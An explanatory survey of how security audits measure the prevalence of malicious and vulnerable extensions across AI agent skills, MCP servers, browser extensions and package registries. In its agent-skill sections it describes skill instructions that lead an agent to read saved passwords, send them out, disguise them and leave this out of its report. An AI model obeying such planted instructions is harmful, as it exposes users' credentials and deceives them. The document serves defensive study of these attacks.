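# Security audits of AI assistant extension ecosystems: how they are done and what they show about prevalence

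## What AI assistant extensions are and what an ecosystem audit measures

An extension is a third-party add-on to an AI assistant, a browser or a development tool. People install extensions from registries, which are catalogues that host the files or index files kept elsewhere, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. These extensions are mostly written by strangers, and they can often reach the same files, accounts and passwords as the assistant they serve. Researchers therefore conduct ecosystem audits, which examine whole registries, or defined samples of them, to learn what share of the extensions is dangerous.

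### The kinds of extension

The first AI assistant extensions were skills for voice assistants. Amazon opened Alexa to outside developers in 2015. Developers write a skill and run its code on servers they control, which receive the user's request and any account details the user agrees to share, such as an address. Amazon tests a skill before listing it, but the developer can change the server code afterwards. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two large audits of voice skills. In 2020, the SkillExplorer project sent machine-written requests to 30,801 skills and compared the data they asked for with their stated policies. Another team compared declared permissions with behaviour across 199,295 Alexa skills.

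In 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. A plugin was a company's web service plus a manifest, a short file that described for the model what the service did and how to call it. The service ran on the company's machines and received whatever ChatGPT sent. OpenAI controlled entry by inviting developers from a waitlist. OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent email or carry out prompt injection, the slipping of instructions into text that a model reads. OpenAI has since dropped these plugins.

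Custom GPTs followed within the year. They run inside ChatGPT, and users build them without coding from instructions, uploaded files and selected tools. A custom GPT can also send parts of a conversation to an outside service. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* says that people and automated systems review published GPTs, but OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that the company does not audit what outside services do with the data. OpenAI is scheduled to retire most custom GPTs on 11 December 2026.

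MCP servers date from late 2024, when the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format that AI applications use to call tools. Anyone can write a server. It runs either on the user's machine, with the user account's access, or on a remote machine that the server's operator controls. The official MCP Registry stores only descriptions that point to servers. It confirms that a publisher owns the account or domain in the server's name, but leaves security scanning to others. Its moderation policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

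Agent skills are the newest kind of extension and the one that most 2026 audits examine. A skill is a folder of instructions and optional scripts, and anyone can write one. The agent follows the instructions and runs any scripts on the user's computer with the user's privileges. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 for its coding agent, Claude Code, and other companies' agents soon supported them. Vetting varies by registry. ClawHub, the registry of the open-source agent OpenClaw, hosts the files and scans them, while skills.rest and skillsmp.com began as indexes of GitHub folders with no mandatory review. By March 2026, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) had collected 238,180 distinct skills from three registries and GitHub.

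The kinds of extension have begun to merge: OpenAI now uses the word "plugin" for a package that can hold skills, a connection to an MCP server, or both. Counting listings would therefore give a different total from counting skills in the same directory. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, automated checks and a review team examine each package before it is listed, and OpenAI then scans any connected server daily.

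### Inside an agent skill

An invented skill for sorting invoices might look like this:

```
invoice-sorter/
├── SKILL.md          name and description, then instructions
├── scripts/
│   └── extract.py    code the agent can run
├── references/
│   └── formats.md    documentation the agent can read
└── assets/
    └── template.csv  a file the agent can fill in
```

The only file a skill must have is SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires this file to open with a header that gives a name and a description, and the rest is free text. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens (word fragments) each. It reads the full instructions when it decides that a skill fits the task, and opens the other files only as the task requires. A short test run can therefore miss a harmful line in a file that the agent seldom opens.

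The header may also list "allowed tools". This list removes confirmation prompts for those tools but does not restrict which tools can be used. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with a readable header declared any tools, and that 457 of those 770 understated what their files could do.

The most familiar way for a skill to cause harm is through code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a skill called math-calculator whose Python script connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the user's machine. A skill can also cause harm without code. Suppose the instructions in invoice-sorter tell the agent to open the file of saved passwords before sorting, add its contents to the summary it sends to the conversion service, and leave this step out of its report. These instructions are dangerous because an agent can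 follow them using tools the user has already given it, whereas nothing would act on them in an ordinary document.

Conventional malware scanners were not built to detect malicious instructions written in natural language. When OpenClaw announced that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal would check every skill on ClawHub, it conceded that such instructions trigger no virus signature. In a small test, *AgentTrap* (2026) ran several scanners over 91 malicious test skills and 50 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged none of them, while a language model reading the same files flagged 80 of the malicious skills and 2 of the benign ones. The model's result may overstate its accuracy, because the model was part of the study's own toolkit and the skills were test cases. VirusTotal also does best on malware that somebody has already reported, and these skills were newly written for testing.

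### Malicious, vulnerable or powerful

Audits often use words such as "risky" or "unsafe" for three different properties. An extension is malicious if its author intends harm. It is vulnerable if it contains a mistake that somebody else could exploit, whatever the author intended. It is powerful if it can do consequential things, such as running commands or reading credentials, which many useful extensions must do. For example, a skill that deploys a website is powerful because it needs the website's password, and it is also vulnerable if it handles that password carelessly.

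In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that 26.1% of 31,132 skills had at least one "vulnerability". Their definition covers deliberate malice, negligent code and dangerous patterns such as overly broad file access, and they acknowledge that their detector cannot reliably tell these apart. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that they thought strongly suggested malice. The vulnerability rate was highest, at 67.4%, among skills for security testing, which often contain attack code by design.

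Pandey and colleagues measured power and intent separately for the same 6,309 listings from two registries. Seven in ten had at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands, and 5.4% received a verdict of suspicious or malicious. The verdicts come from applying thresholds to a language model's scores, and the sample excludes both the most popular skills and the unused ones. The 5.4% also depends on a policy choice about how to classify attack tools that are openly published as such, which made up about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat. ClawHub now makes a similar separation for its users. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* defines "risk level" as how much power a release has and "audit status" as how the user should react to the findings.

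The "vulnerable" category varies most with the auditor's definition. Of the 6,309 listings Pandey and colleagues studied, 2,830 relied on at least one outside component without specifying a fixed version, so a later change to the component could alter the skill unnoticed. If an auditor counted this as a vulnerability, 45% of the sample would be vulnerable for this reason alone. The rate would be close to zero if the auditor counted only working passwords and keys left in the files, since Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 of these in 238,180 skills.

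### Four measures

A flag is a scanner's report that an extension looks suspicious. A flag becomes a confirmed finding when human review, or behaviour observed in a sandbox (an isolated test machine), upholds it. Describing how flags differ from the truth takes four measures, which can be defined using an invented registry of 1,000 extensions.

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
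| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a stated property at a stated time, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of extensions with the property that are flagged by the detector, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of extensions without the property that are not flagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged extensions that actually have the property, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

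Most of this detector's flags are wrong, even though its recall and specificity sound respectable, and its flag rate of 13.5% is 2.7 times the true prevalence. This happens because the detector wrongly flags a tenth of the 950 harmless extensions, which is more than the total number of malicious ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 extensions were malicious, the same recall and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and precision would fall to 7%.

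Real scanners can do worse. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a scanner from the networking company Cisco caught 73 of 80 malicious skills, a recall of 91%, but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones, a specificity of 45%. Its precision was still 69%, because more than half of the test set was malicious. With the same error rates, it would flag about 568 extensions in the invented registry, about 46 of them malicious. Using the flag rate as an estimate of prevalence would therefore give 57% instead of the true 5%.

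### The stages of an audit

Auditors first define the property to count, the registries to cover and the date. They then collect extensions from a sampling frame, the list of everything they could have examined. Some extensions are already lost at this stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues gathered 42,447 skills in December 2025 and analysed 31,132, after removing duplicates, near-empty files, skills in other languages and 7,353 skills whose repositories had vanished. They point out that malicious skills may be overrepresented among those that vanished, since platforms delete malicious skills when they find them.

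Auditors next look for suspicious extensions, usually with pattern matching, a language model or both, and then confirm what the detector flagged. Liu, Chen and colleagues narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287 by matching patterns, to 762 by running the candidates in a sandbox, and to 157 by reading those that remained. Unflagged extensions need checking too, though fewer audits do it. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen listings that their system had labelled benign and found no missed threats, which implies with 95% confidence that less than about 2.1% of the benign listings are threats. With 5,971 benign listings, that still allows for up to about 125 missed threats, compared with 338 flagged ones.

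Auditors then use these counts to estimate prevalence with a margin of error, correcting the flag rate for the detector's known mistakes. Finally, they report their findings to the registries and the public. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported.

### Why outsiders audit registries that scan themselves

Some registries, such as the MCP Registry, leave scanning to others. Those that scan do so to help a user decide about one extension, and a cautious warning does little harm for that purpose. But counting cautious warnings can greatly overstate prevalence. *After the Party* (2026) examined the three scanners whose results ClawHub displayed and found that one, based on a language model, had labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious.

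The three scanners also gave conflicting results on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings they all covered. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that, of the 35,600 ClawHub entries with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three. Some of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different problems, not because they make errors. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector's advisories fell mostly on skills with the milder verdict of "suspicious". No single scanner's total can therefore be used as the share of bad skills.

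Outsiders can also check for risks that a scan of submitted files would miss. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that registries still pointed to and that a stranger could take over. A takeover would have affected 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installations, even if their files were harmless when scanned. Registries also have a commercial interest in making their catalogues look safe, which is reason enough for an outside audit.

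Audits still disagree about how common malicious agent skills are. Published figures range from 0.16%, the share that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious in two registries, to 46.8%, the share that ClawHub's own scanners flagged, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Both figures describe early 2026. If 0.16% of skills everywhere were malicious, a user who installed ten at random would have a 1.6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. If 46.8% were malicious, the chance would be 99.8%.

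## How browser extension audits were done and what they found

Audits of browser extensions began about a decade earlier than audits of agent skills, and their results disagreed just as widely. A browser extension is a small program, written mostly in JavaScript, that adds a function such as ad blocking to a web browser. It comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it requests, and the browser denies it any permission not listed. The main audits examined the Chrome Web Store, Google's registry of extensions for its Chrome browser. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) counted 124,094 extensions there in February 2023. The share of the store's extensions found to have a security problem ranges from 0.12% to 31.5%, depending on the audit.

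### Running extensions on trigger pages

Malicious extensions often act only on certain pages. An extension that steals bank passwords may do nothing on a news site, so an auditor who installs it and browses for a minute will see nothing wrong. *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) addressed this with trigger pages called HoneyPages. When an extension looks for a password field on a HoneyPage, the page creates one, and the auditors record what the extension does with it. To catch extensions that react to web addresses instead of page contents, the team sent each extension simulated requests to the million most popular sites, which took under ten seconds per extension on average.

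They ran 48,332 extensions, nearly all from the store, and used a set of rules to classify them by their recorded behaviour. An extension counted as malicious if, for example, it took passwords from forms or stopped the user from uninstalling it. It counted as suspicious if its behaviour was potentially harmful but could be innocent, such as loading code from another website. They found 130 malicious extensions and 4,712 suspicious ones.

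The headline figure in Tom's Guide's *10 Percent of Chrome Extensions May Be Malicious* (2014) combines extensions labeled malicious with those labeled suspicious. The malicious group alone is 0.27%. Many of the suspicious labels were also very weak evidence. A rule about failed web requests flagged 2,322 extensions, but a failed request often means only that a link has died. Kapravelos and colleagues included this rule because a failed request might have been an attempt to fetch more code.

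Even the 0.27% could be too high or too low. One extension, No Tab Left Behind, allowed only one open tab, so it closed the settings tab during the test, and the rules wrongly flagged this as an attempt to prevent uninstallation. The team studied individual cases by hand and reported clearly abusive extensions to Google, but did not estimate how many of the 130 labels were wrong. Their system would also miss an extension that attacked only in certain countries or only after the user clicked something. An attacker who knew about HoneyPages could write an extension that requested a made-up page element and behaved well whenever the page supplied it.

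### Tracking private data through the browser

Chen and Kapravelos (2018), in *Mystique*, looked only for leaks of private data. They used a technique called taint tracking, in which a modified browser attached an invisible label to private values, such as the address of the page being viewed. When an extension's code copied or transformed a labelled value, the result received the label too. The browser raised an alert if a labelled value reached a network request or the extension's long-term storage. This method can catch data that an extension encrypts before sending, which somebody watching only the network traffic could not read.

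Chen's 2021 dissertation, *Privacy Implications of Emerging Web Technologies*, describes the audit in more detail. The audit ran each extension on 10 real websites and 100 mock pages fitted with HoneyPages. The system flagged 3,809 of 178,893 Chrome extensions, or 2.13%. The 178,893 figure counts versions of 118,083 different extensions, so an extension with five versions in the collection could count five times.

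Chen then checked a random sample of 349 flagged versions by hand. He found that 272 leaked private data and 30 were false alarms, and left 47 undecided because settling them would have taken too long. The stated precision of 90% leaves out the undecided cases. Precision would be 78% if all of them were false alarms and 91% if all of them were leaks. Multiplying these bounds by the flag rate suggests that between 1.7% and 1.9% of versions leaked private data, before allowing for sampling error and any leaks the system missed. The *Hulk* figures can't be corrected this way because nobody checked a random sample of the labels.

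A leak in this sense need not be malicious. An extension that warns people about dangerous websites may have to send each address to a server to look it up. The audit also counted data that an extension had only stored, because the extension might send it later. The finding matters for privacy whatever the developers intended, because the ten most popular extensions with confirmed leaks had more than 60 million users combined.

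### Searching code for exploitable mistakes

*DoubleX* (Fass, Somé and colleagues, 2021) looked for vulnerable extensions rather than malicious ones. Web pages and other extensions can send messages to an extension. If the extension passes a message to a powerful browser function without checking it, a malicious page can use the extension's privileges, for instance to run code on every site the user visits. DoubleX uses static analysis, which means it reads the code without running it. It maps how data can move through the extension and searches for a path from an incoming message to a sensitive function. This method can examine code that runs only on certain pages without having to load those pages.

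The store's index listed 195,265 items in March 2021. Fass and colleagues excluded themes, which contain no code, and items they could not download, leaving 154,484 extensions. DoubleX flagged 278 of them. Two experts reviewed every report, building a working attack where the answer was not obvious, and confirmed that 184 extensions, or 0.12% of the 154,484, were exploitable.

Fass and colleagues could check every flag by hand only because DoubleX raised so few. Somé's earlier tool, *EmPoWeb* (2019), had flagged about 3,300 of 66,000 extensions, and 95% of those flags were false alarms. It mostly looked for extensions that both received messages and used a sensitive function, without establishing that the two were connected. Fass and colleagues also tested DoubleX on 163 flaws that Somé had found, and it detected 151 (93%). This may overstate its recall, because the test could not include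 flaws that both tools miss.

The 0.12% figure covers only flaws that an attacker can exploit through messages. Hsu and colleagues used a much looser criterion and found that 31.5% of extensions contained a JavaScript library with a known vulnerability. They cautioned that such a vulnerability may not be exploitable inside an extension. Either figure could be reported as the share of "vulnerable extensions", although the second is about 260 times the first.

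### Following the store over time

Google does not archive the extensions it removes, so Hsu and colleagues used ChromeStats, an independent service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020. They found that by May 2023 Google had removed 10,426 of the 252,776 extensions in the collection (about 4.1%) because it judged them to contain malware.

The study had no malware detector of its own, and "benign" meant only that an extension had no known problem. Google's labels appear to have been incomplete. Nine screenshot extensions shared an identical script, yet Google removed three of them on separate dates in early 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. In total, 5,552 supposedly benign extensions shared a script with one that had a known problem. This is only a reason to check them, because many developers copy the same harmless code from tutorials. Label errors can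 also affect newer detectors. *It's not Easy* (2025) applied supervised machine learning to malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store, and this method can reproduce mistakes in the labelled examples used to train it.

Duplicates also affect the count. A single developer, who published hundreds of near-identical wallpaper extensions, was responsible for 1,041 of the 10,426 malware removals. Counting developers would therefore give a very different result from counting listings.

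Malware extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days between their last update and their removal. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, since an extension may have been malicious before its last update. I doubt this always holds for extensions from this period, because Chrome's older rules let an extension download new code from an outside server. An extension could turn malicious long after its last update, so counting from that update could overstate how long it was malicious.

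Vulnerable extensions lasted even longer. At least 78 of the 184 that Fass and colleagues identified in 2021 were still in the store two years later and had not been updated. Other extensions turned over quickly, with only about 60% of those added in 2021 still listed after a year. Two audits a year apart would therefore cover substantially different sets of extensions.

Hsu and colleagues also added up the users each malware extension had when Google removed it and got 280 million. This total counts someone with three such extensions three times, so the number of people is lower. The store's user counts are unstable too, because they cover only browsers active in the previous seven days.

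### What Google sees and what outsiders see

Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015), in *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, reported on the Chrome Web Store from inside Google. Over three years they detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. Their system, WebEval, drew partly on developers' reputations and had a recall of 96.5%, though that figure can only cover malware that Google eventually recognised.

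The *Hulk* audit, from around the same time, labelled 0.27% of the extensions it examined malicious. This is compatible with Google's result because Google counted submissions, while *Hulk* mostly examined extensions that remained after Google's removals. The audits also used different detectors and definitions, so the difference between their results does not measure how well Google's review worked.

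The same difference helps explain why Google reports much faster removal than outside researchers do. Jagpal and colleagues removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation, while Hsu and colleagues found that malware stayed online for an average of 380 days after its last update. A crawler that visits once a day has a 1.7% chance of seeing an extension that is online for 25 minutes. Outsiders therefore see mainly the malware that survives, which raises their average. The two figures also cover different years and start from different events, and the first is a median while the second is a mean.

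| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapravelos and colleagues | Extensions that rules labelled malicious | 48,332 extensions | 0.27% |
| Jagpal and colleagues | Extensions that Google detected as malicious | All submissions over three years | Nearly 10% |
| Chen | Versions that leak private data, adjusted for false alarms | 178,893 versions | 1.7–1.9% |
| Fass and colleagues | Extensions exploitable through messages | 154,484 extensions | 0.12% |
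| Hsu and colleagues | Extensions that Google removed for malware | 252,776 extensions listed over almost three years | 4.1% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Extensions with a known vulnerable library | 124,094 extensions on one date | 31.5% |

Google can see rejected uploads, connections between developer accounts and the full record of installations. It can also disable an extension in every browser that has it. Outsiders have only published files and user counts, but they can look for problems that Google's review does not catch. As a test, Fass and colleagues submitted an extension designed to attack two of the vulnerable extensions they had found. Google accepted it a day later. They kept it unlisted, installed it only on their own machine and then removed it.

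Large websites can also find malicious extensions among those their users have installed. In *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues identified more than 1,700 distinct malicious extensions in six weeks at Facebook. This number doesn't give a prevalence figure without a count of all the extensions that Facebook's users had installed.

Audits can find more malicious extensions when outside researchers and the store's operator work together. Sophos' *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip off* describes how outside researchers reported a group of extensions involved in advertising fraud. Google then searched the store for similar ones, which brought the total to more than 500. Many had been active for nearly a year.

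### Google's figure for installations

Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (20 June 2024) stated that less than 1% of all installs from the store that year had been found to include malware. The post does not mention the study by Hsu and colleagues, which appeared the same month, but it is the closest thing to a public reply. At first sight, Google's figure is hard to reconcile with the study's 280 million users of malware.

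Part of the answer is that even 1% of installations can be a large number, such as 10 million if people installed a billion extensions in a year. The data of Hsu and colleagues point against another possible explanation, that malware was concentrated in extensions hardly anyone used and so made up a smaller share of installations than of listings. Malware extensions had an average of 27,000 users and benign ones 11,000. Multiplying these averages by the number of extensions suggests that malware accounted for roughly 10% of all recorded users, compared with 4.1% of listings.

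Timing is a better explanation. Google's figure covers less than six months and includes only malware that Google had already found. If malware still took about a year to discover, the June count would have missed much of the malware people installed in early 2024. The 280 million includes everyone still using an extension when Google removed it, even if they had installed it years earlier. The amount of malware may also have fallen between the two periods, or a few very popular extensions may have inflated the earlier total.

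Both figures can therefore be true. Both rely on Google's judgements of what counts as malware, since Hsu and colleagues took their malware labels from Google. Google published neither the number of installations nor the number found to include malware, so it is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributes.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Many of these methods work on AI assistant extensions with little change. Auditors can save dated copies of a registry, group near-identical files and check a random sample of flags by hand. They can also look more closely at developers with a bad record, because in the Chrome Web Store, developers with at least one malware extension had published almost five on average. Static analysis and taint tracking remain useful for the scripts inside an agent skill and for MCP servers whose code is available.

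Written instructions in agent skills are harder to test in a sandbox than extension code. A HoneyPage works because an extension must call a known browser function to look for a password field, and the auditor can replace that function. But a skill might tell an agent to copy a document "if the user seems to be negotiating a merger". The language model makes this judgement internally, so the auditor has no function call to intercept and must think of the right situation in advance. The agent may also ignore an instruction in one run and follow it in the next, so a single clean run is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

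Static analysis has a similar difficulty. Four of the 12 known flaws that DoubleX missed were in code that used a message's content to choose which function to call. The tool could not tell which function that would be without running the code. With a SKILL.md file, the agent makes most of its choices while running, and the text contains no fixed path from a password to a network request.

Taint tracking loses precision once data passes through a language model. The browser can record each operation that copies or changes a password, but there is no comparable record of which words in a model's summary depend on a password the model has read. An auditor could treat everything the model writes afterwards as tainted, but then many harmless requests would raise alarms. Planting a fake password and searching outgoing traffic for it avoids these false alarms, but fails if the agent has been instructed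 to disguise the password before sending it.

Comparing files for similarity also becomes less reliable. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that renaming variables can defeat their method, and an attacker can reword instructions even more freely without changing their effect.

A browser extension's manifest sets an enforced limit on what the extension can do, though it reveals little about intent. Kapravelos and colleagues found that malicious or suspicious extensions requested much the same permissions as benign ones, while Hsu and colleagues later found that malware typically requested more. An agent skill's header sets no such limit. The harm a skill can do depends on the agent's settings and the user's account, so the same skill can be far more dangerous on one computer than on another.

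## How package registry audits were done and what they found

A package registry is a catalogue of reusable code. Researchers have mostly studied npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and RubyGems (Ruby). Like agent skills, packages have no permission list that limits what they can access. A package has the full privileges of the program that uses it, and on npm and PyPI it can also run a script during installation. Packages depend on other packages, which the installer downloads automatically, so a malicious package can harm people who have never heard of it.

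### How far one compromised package can reach

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among all 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018. Each package's listing names the packages it needs, so the mapping did not require reading any code. If package A needs B and B needs C, installing A also installs B and C. Anyone who installs A therefore implicitly trusts the maintainers of all three, who can publish new versions.

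The average npm package depended directly on only 2.8 others, but those had dependencies of their own, so installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, up to a quarter of the registry. Each of 391 maintainers could affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 maintainers together could affect more than half of the registry.

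These figures describe possible damage. A developer who has pinned a dependency to an exact version will not automatically receive a newly poisoned one, and reach measures the number of packages affected rather than the number of people. But an attack in 2018 suggests the danger was serious. An attacker persuaded the maintainer of the event-stream package to hand it over, then added code to steal from Bitcoin wallets. Event-stream reached 5,466 other packages, and 1,165 packages had at least as much reach.

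The number of vulnerable packages also depends on whether dependencies are counted. About 600 packages, under 0.1% of the registry, had a published security advisory, but for most of the period studied, 30% to 40% of all packages depended on one with an unpatched problem. An auditor of agent skills also has to decide whether to count vulnerabilities in dependencies when a skill's script installs packages from npm or PyPI.

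Auditors who cannot check every package can also prioritize by reach. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting the 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the number of unvetted packages an average installation relies on tenfold. But auditors would have to keep vetting new releases, and one new release of each of the top 400 packages would bring more than 100,000 changed lines to check.

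### Searching whole registries for malware

In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan, Alrawi and colleagues (2020) searched npm, PyPI and RubyGems for unreported malware. They copied all three registries, about 1.34 million packages, and wrote search rules based on 312 known attacks.

Some rules used only metadata to flag packages whose names were nearly identical to those of popular packages (typosquatting) or that shared an author with known malware. Other rules used static analysis to find, for example, code that read a file and sent its contents over the network. The team also installed, imported and ran the packages in isolated containers, recording which files they opened and which servers they contacted. Researchers then read the suspicious packages by hand and adjusted the rules when they found false alarms.

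The researchers reported 339 new malicious packages, or 0.025% of the total, and the registries removed 278 of them. RubyGems was the smallest registry but had 291 of the 339. Its rate of 0.19% was about 47 times npm's. One possible reason is that few people had searched RubyGems before, since only 15 of the 312 known attacks were there, compared with 230 on npm. A count of new malware depends partly on how much earlier searches found.

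The registries did not always agree with the researchers about what was malicious. Npm had removed only 19 of the 41 packages reported to it. One that stayed online, rsa-compat, sent details of the user's system to its developer. Npm's staff were still investigating it because npm had no policy that separated user tracking from theft. Such cases were common, as about three quarters of the packages that Duan and colleagues classed as stealing information took less sensitive details such as usernames and internet addresses.

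The true prevalence was probably higher than 0.025%. The rules were based on known attacks, so they worked best on similar ones. Duan and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could easily evade them. The containers ran only Linux, so malware designed to activate only on Windows would have stayed inactive. A later collection of PyPI malware contained at least 428 packages aimed at Windows and 43 aimed at Linux.

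Stricter rules would have produced many more false alarms. Among the 10,000 most downloaded packages in each registry, 7% on PyPI and 10% on RubyGems used functions that run text as code. Attackers often use these functions, but so do honest developers. One harmless package downloaded code from GitHub and ran it immediately, as some of the malware did.

### What collections of known malware can show

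For *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), Ohm, Plate and colleagues searched security advisories and blogs for packages that had been used in real attacks and had already been caught. They found 469. The advisories named the packages but didn't include their code, and the registries had usually deleted them. The team recovered 174 from archives and mirrors (copies of a registry that other organisations run).

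A collection like this helps show how attacks work. Of the 174 packages, 61% used typosquatting, 56% attacked during installation and 49% disguised their code. Like the browser extensions that wait for certain pages, 41% checked a condition, such as the operating system or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet, before acting.

The packages behind these percentages came from a smaller number of attacks. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the packages belonged to 21 clusters, mostly because they shared malicious code. Counting each cluster once and adding the 17 remaining packages gives 38 separate cases. The largest cluster had 36 packages, so one attacker's habits could shift any of the percentages by up to 21 points.

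The packages had been available for an average of 209 days (median 67) before anyone publicly reported them. These figures could be too high because, as in the Chrome Web Store audits, short-lived malware is probably underrepresented, since mirrors are less likely to have copied it. They could also be too low because they leave out malware that nobody has found. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, so a collection of known malware made in 2023 could not have included it.

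Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, collected a much larger set of 2,035 malicious PyPI packages and looked for them on 14 mirrors. Tsinghua University's mirror still had 1,661 of them, or 82%, although the paper's introduction gives 89%. Alibaba's mirror had only five. Some mirroring software copies new packages but not deletions, so malware can remain available after PyPI removes it.

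The 82% is probably too high as an estimate for all malware, because Guo and colleagues used the Tsinghua mirror to obtain packages that PyPI had deleted and could not collect any that had vanished from every source. Their statement that over 72% of malicious packages remained "for an extended period" after discovery means only that the time from discovery to the last recorded download was longer than the time from release to discovery. A package discovered one day after release and last downloaded two days after that would count.

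These counts don't measure prevalence. Dividing the 2,035 malicious packages by the roughly 400,000 projects on PyPI in 2022 would give 0.5%, but that is neither the share on any given day, because PyPI had already deleted many of the malicious packages, nor the share of everything ever uploaded, because the collection leaves out undiscovered malware. Comparisons between registries can also mislead. Npm accounted for 80% of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues identified but only 63% of those they obtained, because they recovered 29% of the npm packages and 90% of those from RubyGems.

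### Why PyPI switched off its scanner

PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020, and its administrators disabled them two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two PyPI maintainers and an academic to find out why. Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. They were willing to spend around 20 minutes a week on malware reports, and each report took about a minute to assess, so the genuine cases alone took up all of that time.

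Vu and colleagues then tested PyPI's checks and two other scanners on 168 malicious packages and 986 randomly chosen ones. They ran each scanner first on setup.py, a file that can run during installation, and then on all Python files. They assumed the random packages were harmless, and estimated that any malicious ones among them could change the error rates by only about one percentage point. The last column below shows how many false alarms each scanner would raise in a week with 19,980 harmless releases, given its false alarm rate.

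| Scanner | Files scanned | Malicious packages flagged | Random packages flagged | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's checks | setup.py | 58.9% | 14.9% | 3,000 |
| PyPI's checks | All Python files | 85.7% | 67.8% | 13,500 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | setup.py | 50.6% | 33.1% | 6,600 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor | All Python files | 85.1% | 77.2% | 15,400 |
| Bandit4Mal | setup.py | 66.7% | 70.2% | 14,000 |
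| Bandit4Mal | All Python files | 90.5% | 84.6% | 16,900 |

Even at the lowest false alarm rate, a scanner would create about 50 hours of work a week and catch about 12 of the 20 malicious packages. The scanners did even worse on 1,430 popular packages. When reading all the files, PyPI's checks flagged 94.2% of these, a higher share than for malicious packages. Popular packages average about 32,000 lines of code, compared with 1,400 for the malicious ones, so they have more places where a rule can match by accident.

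Requiring several alerts before flagging a package did not reliably separate malicious packages from harmless ones. When PyPI's checks scanned setup.py files, no malicious package triggered more than three alerts, while one harmless package triggered 45. A threshold of four would therefore have missed every malicious package and still produced false alarms.

Even a much better scanner could overwhelm the administrators. If it caught all 20 malicious releases in a week and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise 40 alerts, half of them false, and reviewing them would take twice the time available. Vu and colleagues concluded that the false alarm rate should be at most 0.001%, or about one false alarm every five weeks. A scanner that blocks releases would need an even lower rate, since each mistake would hold up an innocent developer.

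PyPI's administrators mainly wanted to stop frequent, low-effort attacks and did not expect to catch everything. Many malicious packages had almost no downloads apart from those by automated mirrors. The administrators relied on security companies and independent researchers, who sorted through the false alarms in return for publicity. The number of packages PyPI removed therefore depended on how much outsiders searched, so it was a poor guide to how much malware there was.

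### A scanner tuned to the time available

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a machine-learning scanner whose false alarm rate the user can adjust. They tested it on about 92,000 PyPI releases collected over 37 days, 216 of which they identified as malicious. The table shows how many malicious releases the scanner caught at four settings. Review time is counted as one minute per alert, including false alarms.

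| Maximum false alarm rate | Malicious releases caught | False alarms | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 29 hours |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 33 minutes |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 21 minutes |

Montaruli and colleagues recommended the 0.1% setting for PyPI because reviewing its false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week. But administrators prefer to also check malicious packages before removing them, which raises the total to 33 minutes. Limiting the reviews to 20 minutes a week would mean missing almost two thirds of the known malware.

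The 216 malicious releases were 0.24% of the sample, about ten times the share that Duan and colleagues found. As with the Chrome Web Store, the two figures measure different things, because Montaruli and colleagues examined new releases as they arrived, while Duan and colleagues searched for unreported malware in registries that had already deleted many known cases.

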